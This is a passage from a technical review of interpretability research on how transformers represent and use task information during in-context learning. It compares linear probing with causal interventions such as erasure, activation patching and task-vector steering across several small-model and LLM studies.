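The experiments tested state tracking and provide little direct evidence about in-context learning. The models had learned each task through training, with no examples in the prompt, and the probes looked for the running state, which was also the correct answer. For parity, the erasures were at or near the last layer. A model's output layer works much like a linear probe for the answer, so erasing the answer just before it should ruin accuracy. The small transformer trained on brackets is a more informative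 case. Removing 32 directions after the first of its four layers lowered accuracy by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

Jiang removed 23 directions at one layer of a small Mamba network. A new probe for parity then scored 0.514, close to chance, but the network performed as well as before. So the network did not need the linearly decodable information at that layer, though it may still have used a non-linear version.

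### Brackets and a single attention edge

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next bracket in sequences such as *([{}])*. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues trained probes for the number of open brackets (depth) and for the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs.

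Accuracy here is for matching brackets at least ten positions apart. Each activation has 64 numbers. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing a few distance directions had almost no effect.

| Dimensions removed | Change after removing distance directions | Change after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
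| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

In the harder versions, preventing the second layer from attending to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. The model clearly depends on the connection to the matching bracket, but the random control is a weak comparison. The second layer normally puts about 98% of its attention on the matching bracket, so a random connection receives almost none.

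Sharma and colleagues do not report refitting the depth and distance probes after the removal, so both kinds of information may have remained. The distance probe was also weak, with a correlation of only 0.35 between predicted and true distances, so removing its directions may have missed much of the information about distance.

The probes were also trained on activations from the final layer. If the deletions were made there too, as the paper's description suggests, they came after the model's search for the matching bracket and could not have disrupted it. When Sharma and colleagues removed the same kind of directions from the vectors that determine the second layer's attention, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no random control for this test but accept that the attention mechanism probably uses these directions. The earlier deletions are therefore better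 evidence that the final output does not depend on a few depth and distance directions than that the model never uses depth or distance.

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives an example of redundancy. They trained four models to make a verb agree with its subject, then blocked the second layer's connection from the verb position to the subject. Accuracy fell to chance in three models but not in the fourth, because its first layer carried some of the same information. Blocking the connection in both layers made that model fail too.

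### The missing test of task identity

No published study appears to have erased task identity during in-context learning, confirmed the erasure with a new probe, and then measured few-shot accuracy. The closest behavioural test is Yin and Steinhardt's ablation of attention heads, but ablating a head removes more than task identity, and other heads may still carry the task.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, provide indirect evidence from Llama-3-8B. They patched activations from prompts with consistent examples into prompts with corrupted ones. Patching a task-related subspace of 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other dimensions restored none.

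The second result resembles a removal test. The patched activation has corrupted values in the task subspace and intact values everywhere else, as it would if that subspace were resampled in an intact run. The model's failure suggests that it depends on the subspace, but any unpatched positions still came from the corrupted prompt, which could also explain the failure. A new probe trained on the remaining dimensions would show whether the task could still be decoded from them.

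Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, suggest which directions to erase. They define the task vector for task *k* as

θ_k = average activation for task *k* − average activation over all tasks,

in the limit of a long prompt. These vectors span exactly the directions along which the task averages differ. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, such as rolls of biased dice, Yan and colleagues found that the models handled familiar tasks by mixing these vectors. For unfamiliar tasks, they used a nearly perpendicular set of directions. If language models work the same way, erasing the task vectors should harm familiar tasks much more than new ones.

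A direct test would have to erase the task at every position from the first example answer onwards, and at each layer in turn. Otherwise, later attention heads could retrieve it again from the examples. Newly trained probes would then have to fail to decode the task from unseen items at every layer. A control would remove the same number of random directions, chosen so that activations vary as much along them as along the erased ones. Ordinary text prediction should also remain nearly intact after the erasure. If few-shot accuracy still fell to the zero-shot level, the model would need linearly decodable task identity. If accuracy remained high, the model might be encoding the task non-linearly, or answering by comparing the query with individual examples without first identifying the task.

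## Cases where decoding and intervention agree

Researchers come closest to a complete test when they train a small transformer on artificial tasks, because they then know every task the model has seen and can calculate an ideal predictor's answer to any prompt. In several of these models, the task that a classifier decodes from an activation is also the task the model performs when researchers transplant that activation.

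### Clusters that form during training

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on a form of linear regression. Each prompt had up to 20 worked examples, each pairing a list of 16 numbers with a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The 16 numbers fell into four groups of four. Only one group had non-zero weights in any one prompt, and that group defined the task. A model that identifies the group needs about four examples to estimate its four weights, while a model that doesn't may need 16.

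At first, the activations for different tasks were poorly separated, and the model's errors resembled those of a general method that considers all 16 inputs. The activations for one task then split off from the rest, and the model began to solve that task by estimating only four weights. Later, the activations for the other three tasks separated too, and the model was using the best possible method for all four. In one repeat of the training, all four tasks improved together.

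To test whether the model used this separation, Han and colleagues replaced the layer-5 activation with the average activation for another task. Halfway through training, the model had only two clusters, one for the first task and one for the other three. Swapping averages within the cluster of three had no effect or slightly reduced the error, but using an average from the other cluster raised it sharply. By the end of training, each task had its own cluster, and the average from any wrong task raised the error. The two-cluster stage is the most informative because decoding and intervention both found two groups, even though the researchers had labelled four tasks.

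### The task-decodability score

Han and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models, using a score that requires no training. They recorded the activation just before the answer for 100 prompts per task. They then predicted each activation's task by majority vote among the ten nearest other activations. The task-decodability score is the share of correct predictions at the layer where that share is highest.

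Han and colleagues used two families of six tasks. In one, the model had to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. In the other, it had to apply an operator such as AND or XOR to two five-digit binary numbers. Each family also had a "null" task with random answers. Tasks with higher scores tended to have higher accuracy in two Llama-3.1 and three Gemma-2 models. Scores and accuracy also rose together as OLMo-7B trained, although many things improve during training. The paper shows these trends as plots with fitted lines but gives no correlation coefficients. Each family also has few tasks.

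The share of 1s in the answers is also a confound in the binary tasks. With random inputs, 1s make up a quarter of the digits in AND answers, three quarters in OR answers, and half in XOR and XNOR answers. Random answers are also half 1s, and XOR and XNOR were the two operators whose activations overlapped with the null task. The score may therefore partly reflect how many 1s the examples contain.

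The causal evidence comes from patching Llama-3.1-8B. Inserting the average activation for the correct task improved performance by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks, and inserting the null average reduced it by up to about 15%. For overlapping tasks the figures were about 2% and 6%. The model therefore uses what is in these activations, and more so when the tasks are easy to tell apart. It doesn't follow that raising the score would raise accuracy, as the same model shows under other changes:

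| Llama-3.1-8B | Score, parts of speech | Accuracy | Score, binary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task stated in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 percentage points, although it cannot change the decodability score, which comes from an earlier layer. Stating the task made parts of speech almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy by only 9 points. Han and colleagues warn that the score may reflect the added words in this case. Tuning the first ten layers raised both the score and accuracy, but it trained those layers to give correct answers and may have changed much besides the separation of tasks. The score is a useful predictor of performance, but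 these results do not show that the two are causally related.

### What a transplanted vector contains

A successful transplant shows that a vector carries enough information to switch the task, but vectors with quite different contents could do that. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) resolved this ambiguity for a two-layer transformer in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained the model to predict the next state in sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

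A model can do this by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and this also works for chains it has never seen. Alternatively, it can work out which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's table. Gibson and colleagues traced the second method to a simple circuit. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

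φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).

The last MLP then combines this task vector φ with the current state to make the prediction.

In a model trained on 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vectors for one sequence with those from a sequence generated by a different chain. The model still started from the current state of the original sequence, but it predicted the next state using the other chain's probabilities. The task vectors were therefore sufficient to select the chain.

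The vector might contain the posterior over chains (the probability of each chain given the sequence so far) or two-point statistics (how often each state follows each other state). Patching would give the same result in both cases, because the last MLP could work out the chain from either. The vector's contents would still differ. For example, if all the chains behaved identically after state 3, the two-point statistics would include how often each state follows state 3, but the posterior would not, because that information would not help to identify the chain.

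Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to identify the chain from φ and another to recover the two-point statistics. The two losses are not directly comparable, and a vector designed for one purpose will contain much of the information needed for the other. To put them on a common scale, they trained two simplified versions of the circuit, one whose vectors made the chain as easy as possible to decode and one that did the same for the statistics. They also trained cross-objective decoders, which try to recover each kind of information from the vectors designed for the other. For each kind they calculated

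rescaled loss = (L_model − L_own) / (L_cross − L_own),

where L_model is the loss on the transformer's vectors, L_own the loss on vectors designed for that information, and L_cross the loss on vectors designed for the other kind. If these were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the rescaled loss would be 0.25. A value of 0 means that the transformer's vectors are as good as purpose-built ones, and a value of 1 means that they are no better than a by-product.

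The rescaled loss for decoding two-point statistics was above 1 for every number of chains and every vector width tested. The loss for decoding the chain's identity was below 1 when there were not too many chains for the vector's width, and in that range the vector seems to represent the posterior. With more chains, neither decoder passed the test. A linear decoder could miss statistics stored in a non-linear form.

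Gibson and colleagues also trained a minimal version of the circuit on a very large number of chains. When its task vector had at least about 100 numbers, one for each pair of states, the circuit learned to read transition statistics from the vector and could predict new chains. The same circuit structure can therefore support either code, so researchers have to decode the vector to find out which one a model has learned.

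### Setting the weights of a mixture

If a model represents a posterior, its activations should vary smoothly between tasks as the evidence changes. Yan and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained on three biased dice, three Markov chains or three regression problems. The three task vectors, again measured from the overall average, form the corners of a triangle. (The general name for this shape, with any number of corners, is a simplex.) In the middle layers, they found that

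h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν,

where μ is the average activation at that position, θ₁ to θ₃ are the task vectors, and ν depends only on the current token. The weights β₁ to β₃ are never negative and add up to 1.

These weights closely followed the posterior. Suppose three dice are equally likely at the start and show a six with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The posterior is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) after one six and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) after two. The activation should therefore move from the centre of the triangle towards the first corner. For the Markov chains, the weights explained 98% of the variance in the posterior on held-out data, compared with 16% for weights based on random vectors of the same length.

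To test whether later layers use the weights, Yan and colleagues drew new weights at random and moved the activation to the corresponding point in the triangle. They left the part of the activation perpendicular to the triangle unchanged. If the model treats the weights as probabilities, its output should now be a mixture of the three tasks' predictions in the proportions given by the new weights. They compared the output with this mixture using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Moving the activation reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

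Further controls on the Markov chains show what the steering depends on:

| Steering | Divergence from the target mixture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| Correct corners | 0.062 |
| Correct corners, most likely task only | 0.092 |
| Triangle rotated by 60° in its plane | 0.112 |
| Two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| All three corners reassigned | 0.198 |
| Random vectors | 0.223 |

The rotated and relabelled triangles lie in the same plane as the correct one, so finding the right plane is not enough to steer the model. Yan and colleagues say that wrongly assigned corners fail to steer it, although the divergence falls somewhat. This is probably because the unsteered model has usually settled on one task, and even the wrong mixture tends to be closer to the target than a single task is. The relabelled triangles' divergence of 0.143 to 0.198 is therefore a fairer baseline for the correct triangle's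 0.062 than the unsteered model's divergence.

Yan and colleagues also removed the plane from models trained on three common tasks and a number of rare ones. The models lost at least 84% of the benefit they got from context on the common tasks, but at most 13% on new tasks. When the researchers instead removed a set of perpendicular directions, chosen for their effect on the rare tasks, the models lost 85% to nearly 100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on the common ones. The plane is thus necessary for familiar tasks in these models. For the dice and Markov chains, however, the loss on common tasks exceeded 100%. The models did worse than they would with no context, so the edit must have done more than delete the task.

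*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports a similar result for a hidden cause with several effects. Moving the activation along the decoded direction for the cause changed the predictions for the cause and its unseen effects together, as Bayes's rule requires.

### Small models and known alternatives

Even in a small model with a known structure, whether decoding and intervention agree can depend on how the researcher fits the probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a transformer trained on a process with three hidden states, where an ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded these probabilities almost perfectly (error 0.0001), but steering along its directions barely changed the output and left an error of 0.214. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, decoded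 less accurately (error 0.004), but its steering error was only 0.002.

The reason lies in the weight that each probe gives to a principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. One with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10, although it hardly varies and the model may ignore it. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues found a similar pattern for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where steering along the unpenalised probe's direction was no better than doing nothing. They chose the ridge penalties that steered best, so part of the agreement is a product of selection. Yan and colleagues' task vectors are differences between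 averages and do not inflate quiet directions in this way, which may be one reason they steer well.

Calculating a posterior over tasks also requires a list of tasks and their initial probabilities. Yan and colleagues could calculate one because there were three tasks, but nobody has such a list for a language model, and its tasks are likely to overlap. When Han and colleagues trained a transformer on eight regression tasks with overlapping groups of inputs, the overlapping tasks never fully separated. They also report a model that learned several kinds of regression well even though the activations for each kind overlapped, apparently because the same attention heads solved them all. This second result is less certain because the paper's appendix describes the same plot as showing clear separation for a different set of regressions. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language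 Models* (2025) found that when a task depends on a continuous quantity, the activations contain low-dimensional subspaces whose shape mirrors that quantity, so activations need not form separate clusters.

The number of tasks also matters. Gibson and colleagues' transformer memorised only some chains when there were more than about 256, and they estimate that it would memorise none beyond roughly 5,000 to 7,000. A larger model could presumably memorise more. Some tasks may not have a compact vector. When Yan and colleagues hid one of 16,796 bracket strings among random tokens, the model's activations tracked the full sequence of brackets so far instead of settling into a stable state for each string.

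The evidence is thinner for pretrained language models. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. They had no exact posterior for comparison and did not intervene. Tang and colleagues intervened in Llama-3-8B. Inserting the task subspace from a prompt about a different relation redirected the answers towards that relation, while random subspaces of the same size and subspaces from other tasks had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. Tang and colleagues limit their claim to structured families of tasks. Their experiments show that a small subspace carries the task, but not that positions within it correspond to probabilities, as they do in Yan and colleagues' small transformers.

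## Task information that can be decoded but is not shown to be used

In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, the task that a classifier decodes from activations is usually the task the model performs when researchers copy those activations into another prompt. The two results often differ in pretrained language models, where a classifier can identify the task at many tokens whose activations have no effect when copied.

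### Five tokens and one that transfers

Li and colleagues ran both tests on the same five format tokens in each prompt example: "Q", the colon after it, the new line, "A", and the colon just before the answer. For each token, they trained a classifier to choose among 14 tasks, and they also copied the token's activation from a few-shot prompt onto the same token in a zero-shot prompt. They searched for the best layer separately for each token, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain a failure.

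In Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the classifier identified the task almost perfectly at all five tokens once the prompt contained a complete example. Patching worked well only at the colon before the answer. At the other four tokens, accuracy after patching was close to zero on most tasks. The exceptions included picking the first of five words, where a model can score points by repeating the start of the input. Results were similar in three Qwen3 models, though patching also had some success at "Q".

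The classifier also did well on the nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, though the lengths of the lists and answers may have helped. To see how similar the signal is from token to token, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the four tokens where patching mostly fails and tested it on the colon, where patching works, using new prompts and 30 tasks. It was right 74.5% of the time on the list tasks and every time on the others, compared with about 3% by chance.

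The classifier may still rely on information other than what drives the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues measured how much of the classifier's weights lay within the 20 main directions along which the transplantable vectors vary. The share was 40–60% for the simpler tasks and only 10–25% for most list tasks. The activation at the last colon could therefore contain one component that appears at every format token and another that forms only at that colon and produces the behaviour.

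### How inert the other tokens are

Li and colleagues describe the task signal at the other tokens as "inert", but two of their experiments suggest that this word is too strong. In the first, they took the activation from the colon after "Q" and inserted it at the colon before the answer in a zero-shot prompt. This partly restored performance on some tasks, so the earlier colon held task information that the model could use once it was moved to the later one.

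The second experiment patched in the opposite direction, taking the activation from the colon before the answer and inserting it at other tokens. In Qwen3, this restored performance on some tasks from several positions, so later attention heads can read the task from those tokens when a suitable vector is there. A patch from "Q" to "Q" can fail because the vector lacks the right content or because nothing reads that position, and swapping vectors between positions helps distinguish these two causes. The results varied considerably between tasks and models.

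Even at the colon before the answer, task information that a classifier can decode does not always transfer with the vector. Vectors taken after more examples worked better for 12 of the 14 tasks, but not for counting the colours or counting the fruits in a list of three words. The Gemma models improved at both counting tasks with more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. The counting tasks also transferred poorly in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that a single vector doesn't trigger. Adding a function vector instead of overwriting the colon did not solve the problem in Qwen3.

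Tasks with several parts are a clearer case. In one, the model has to give the antonym of a word and then the maker of a product, so *opponent, iDisk* becomes *ally, Apple*. The classifier can tell this task from others that also begin with an antonym. But when Li and colleagues inserted the vector from the colon into a zero-shot prompt, the model performed only the first part.

They then patched the comma in the answer, just before the model produces the next item. The table shows accuracy on that item, averaged over six tasks of this kind.

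| Model | Vector from the colon | Vector from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

So the models seem to prepare the second part of the task only when they reach it. The classifier's success at the colon may come partly from the vocabulary of the later items. The comma vectors were still much less effective than vectors for single tasks, and Li and colleagues think the full instruction for the second part may be spread over the colon and the comma.

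### One token against five examples

Cheng and Zhang found an even sharper contrast between decoding and transfer in Llama-3.2-3B. From layer 4 onwards, their probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. They then averaged the activation at that token over ten prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts for another. They counted a transfer when the model gave the correct answer for the first task. The transfer rate was 0% at all 28 layers, and also 0% at the first token of the query.

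Replacing the activations at all the example tokens together, by contrast, could change the task the model performed. When Cheng and Zhang took these activations from prompts for capitalising a word and inserted them at layer 8 of prompts for writing a word twice, the model capitalised the query 96% of the time. Replacing only the activations at the example answers gave 94%, and replacing only those at the example inputs gave 0%. Inserting random noise of the same size also gave 0%.

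The 96% is for one pair of tasks, tested on 50 queries. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, but the full results printed in the paper average about 12%. Seven pairs reached 50% or more.

Some individual scores are hard to interpret. Transfer from capitalising to doubling a number was 100%, but capitalising a number leaves it unchanged, so the model could get a perfect score by repeating the query. Transfer in the other direction was 0%, but a word can't be doubled, so there was no correct answer. Cheng and Zhang suggest that capitalising has the more general output template, but the asymmetry may come from the scoring.

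*Single-Position Intervention Fails* concludes from its failed single-token patches that the task is distributed over the examples. But it tried these patches at only three positions, which did not include the colon just before the answer, where Li and colleagues' patches worked. The original task-vector experiments also patched the last token, and a single patch there could override examples of a different task up to 95% of the time. The paper's title is therefore too broad.

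Cheng and Zhang also attribute the earlier successes to averaging over prompts, which they say captures the distributed information. But their own single-token patches were also averaged over ten prompts, so averaging can't account for the difference.

The number of tokens they replaced mattered a great deal. These are average transfer rates for three pairs of tasks that transferred well, with the replaced answer tokens chosen at random:

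| Answer tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang take this to mean that every answer token contributes necessary information. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that adding strong noise to the last example token never reduced accuracy. A simpler reading is that the two tasks compete. The prompt still contains five examples of its own task, and after ten of 19 answer tokens have changed, the other nine still demonstrate it. The original task may continue to determine the output until almost all of its answer tokens have changed.

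### What noise on the query destroys

Cheng and Zhang also added noise with three times the activations' standard deviation at the first token of the query. This reduced accuracy by 53–100% in layers 0 to 14 and by at most 7% from layer 16 onwards. They conclude that the query position is necessary but not sufficient for the task.

The noise may instead have destroyed the query word. A model that has lost the word *cat* can't write *CAT*, even if it still has the information that the task is to capitalise. A researcher could check whether the noise destroyed the task information or the query word by looking at the wrong answers. If the model capitalises some other word, it has kept the task information but lost the query word.

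Another of their experiments suggests that lost information isn't the whole explanation either. Replacing the activation at this token at layer 14 with an average from a different task left accuracy at 93%. The replacement should have removed most of the activation's information about the query word and the original task, but accuracy hardly depended on that information by then. Noise at that layer probably did damage by putting the model into a state it never normally enters.

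### Output templates

Cheng and Zhang use "output template" to mean a pattern such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word". Their main evidence that the examples supply templates comes from pairs of tasks that share an operation but differ in format.

| Source | Target | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | Capitalise and add a full stop | 0% |
| Length as a digit | Length as a word | 0% |
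| *cat cat* | *cat, cat* | 90% |
| Positive or negative | Good or bad | 100% |
| Good or bad | Positive or negative | 95% |
| Positive or negative | + or − | 55% |
| + or − | Positive or negative | 25% |

The first two rows show that the activations contain more than the operation, since an abstract representation of "capitalise" should work whether or not the answers end in a full stop. But adding a full stop after every answer also shifts the later tokens, and Cheng and Zhang inserted the activations position by position. For their best pair, shuffling the positions cut transfer from 95% to 55%. Some of the failures may therefore come from misaligned positions.

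It is unclear whether the sentiment results show a template for classifying sentiment that is separate from the particular labels, as Cheng and Zhang think. By their definition of transfer, the model must have answered with the source's labels, so the activations also carried those words.

They also report that transfer from "write the word twice" to "write the word *n* times" was 100% when *n* was 2 and 0% when it was 3 or 4, which they take as strong evidence that the template specifies the number of tokens. But when *n* is 2, both tasks have the same answer (e.g. *cat cat*), so the model could score 100% even if the patch did nothing. Their own check across pairs found no significant link between matching token counts and transfer.

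The format clearly matters in these experiments. But most of the patches replaced everything at the example tokens, including the format, the operation and traces of the words, so the experiments don't show that the model has only a template. To test the template hypothesis, researchers would need to change the format in the activations without changing the operation, or the reverse.

### Why a patch at one token can fail

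The two studies seem to disagree about whether task information is located in one place or many. A patch at a single token might fail for at least three reasons, and considering them makes the studies easier to reconcile.

| Reason for the failure | What should work instead |
|---|---|
| Other tokens hold the same information and outweigh the patch | Patching all the copies together |
| Attention heads have already copied the information to a later token | Patching the later token, or the same token at an earlier layer |
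| The model does not use the information at that token | Nothing at that token |

Cheng and Zhang's results fit a combination of the first two explanations. Patching works when it covers all the examples but not when it covers only one token, as we would expect if the information is redundant. The effect also depends strongly on the layer. For their best pair, transfer rose from 5% at layer 0 to a peak of 96% at layer 8, then fell to 30% by layer 12 and 10% by layer 16.

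The figure at layer 0 is probably low because averaging at that stage blends the vectors of unrelated words. The fall after layer 8 would be expected if heads at later tokens were collecting task information from the examples. By layer 16, they would have most of what they need. Li and colleagues' vectors also worked best in the middle layers, at the token where the collected information would arrive.

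The study's best evidence of decodable information that the model doesn't use comes from the late layers. At layer 20, the probe still identified the task perfectly at the last example token, yet replacing the activations of every example token switched the task only 8% of the time. Most of these figures come from ten queries on one pair of tasks, and the probe read only one of the replaced tokens, but the difference is large.

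Li and colleagues used zero-shot prompts, which have no examples, so competition from other examples can't explain their failures. The vector at "Q" was the only source of task information in the prompt, and it wasn't enough. This result is closer to the third explanation, but it only shows that the vector was not sufficient by itself. In an ordinary few-shot run, several weak signals at format tokens might contribute together. To show that these signals are unused, a study would have to erase the task information from all of these tokens and find no loss of few-shot accuracy. Neither study did this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on patching one token at one layer.

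### A map learned from a random walk

The same question arises for information richer than a task label. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with the words from a long random walk over the grid, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before, as in *apple bird milk sand*. The prompt did not mention the grid, and the model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word.

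Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over a recent stretch of the walk, then plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. After enough steps, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the average activation for word *i*, and A_ij is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggested that the model first learns the map and then uses it to predict the next word.

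Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a map for anything else in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable for a context if it "plays a causal role in responding to that context", and inert for that context otherwise. It is flexibly deployable if it is also deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it. A representation can therefore be deployable for one prompt and inert for another, much as the motion signal in a monkey's prefrontal cortex affects the monkey's choice under only one of two cues.

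They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The first experiment used the same kind of walk in two conditions. In the prefilled condition, the walk appeared in the model's own unfinished reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the walk appeared in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after several formatting tokens.

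Models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even with longer walks. The paper shows the accuracies only in a plot. The geometry was about as good in the instruction condition, if anything slightly better, so worse geometry does not explain the lower accuracy.

### Using the map for a new rule

In the second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule for moving from one place on the map to another, such as "two steps down", and then gave a new starting word. Applying the rule requires information about where the words are on the map. Lepori and colleagues used up to ten examples per prompt and 1,000 random placements of the words.

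Models did best on the 4 × 4 grid, where they reached about 40% for rules of one and two steps. For a one-step rule, this is not far above the 33.3% expected from choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk. The same random choice would give 53.3% on the line of 16 words.

The two-step result on the small grid has a similar weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. Only eight words have another word two steps below them, and the prompt uses six of these as examples. The examples and the query together contain 13 of the 16 words. A model that picked one of the remaining three at random would be right a third of the time without using any information about the grid.

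To check whether the models could learn the rule at all, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the small grid. Those models could therefore learn the rule from the examples, but had difficulty getting the positions from the walk.

Other work also suggests that models handle a stated structure better than one they have to infer. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the days of the week had a new order, such as one beginning with Wednesday and then Monday. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the layout of the activations had a similarity of 0.87 to the new order and −0.03 to the usual one. By contrast, when Park and colleagues taught a new order through examples of neighbouring days, the usual circle remained dominant and the new one appeared only in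 weaker directions.

David and Fomin also replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another, and the largest models then gave the day that followed the second one in the new order. This would happen if the models used the new layout, but also if the activation held only the name of the day or the answer itself, so the swap is weaker evidence about the layout than about the day.

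Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored at or near 100% when given explicit coordinates. Stronger models have since replaced all of these and may not fail on grids. The failures also provide no evidence about activations, which Lepori and colleagues could not access in these models.

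### Evidence without an intervention

Lepori and colleagues define "inert" causally, but they did not change any activations. Their evidence is that the models answer badly even when the geometry of the map looks good. This shows that the models don't use the map successfully, but the map could still affect their answers if they use it and apply the rule wrongly.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the geometry of the words in the walk with that of the same words in the examples of the rule. The geometry was clearly worse in the examples, where the model would need it. They treat this as evidence that the model fails to use the map, but it may also mean that the model doesn't have much of a map at those tokens.

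### Induction circuits as a simpler explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model can predict the next word in a walk without any map, by using an induction circuit. In this circuit, previous-token heads copy information about each token into the position after it, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current token earlier in the walk. If *bird* once followed *apple*, the circuit predicts *bird* the next time *apple* appears. These predictions are always valid because consecutive words in a walk are neighbours.

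Arditi scored all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for these two roles and set the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero. Accuracy here is the total probability the model assigns to valid neighbours.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid still visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
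| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

Without the induction heads, the model kept the grid geometry but lost most of its accuracy, so the geometry is not enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the geometry and the accuracy. This doesn't show whether the model needs the geometry, because the induction circuit needs these heads either way.

Arditi's explanation for the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, word *i* becomes

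ẽ_i = e_i + (average of e_j over the neighbours *j* of *i*),

where e_i is the word's original vector. A line of three words, *apple – bird – car*, shows how this creates a map. Suppose their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that all three are equally far apart. After mixing they become

- *apple*: (1, 1, 0)
- *bird*: (½, 1, ½)
- *car*: (0, 1, 1)

The vector for *bird* is now exactly halfway between the other two, so the three words lie on a straight line in the right order. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and one round of mixing produced a clear 4 × 4 grid. Individual activations in Llama also fit the idea. For example, when *math* came after *plane*, its activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

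Arditi acknowledges gaps in this account. Real heads transform the vectors they copy instead of simply adding them. Also, previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many steps, so something else must contribute.

Induction circuits would also explain much of what Lepori and colleagues found. In the prefilled condition, the model predicts directly from the last word of the walk, which an induction head can look up. In the instruction condition, formatting tokens come in between, so the current token no longer matches anything in the walk. In the examples of a rule, the tokens before a word are no longer its neighbours from the walk in the usual way, so mixing should produce a poorer map. For a two-step rule, the walk contains no direct transition to copy. On this view, the model had a record of which words had followed which, and the map was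 a by-product of that record rather than a general map that the model failed to use.

### Whether copying is the whole explanation

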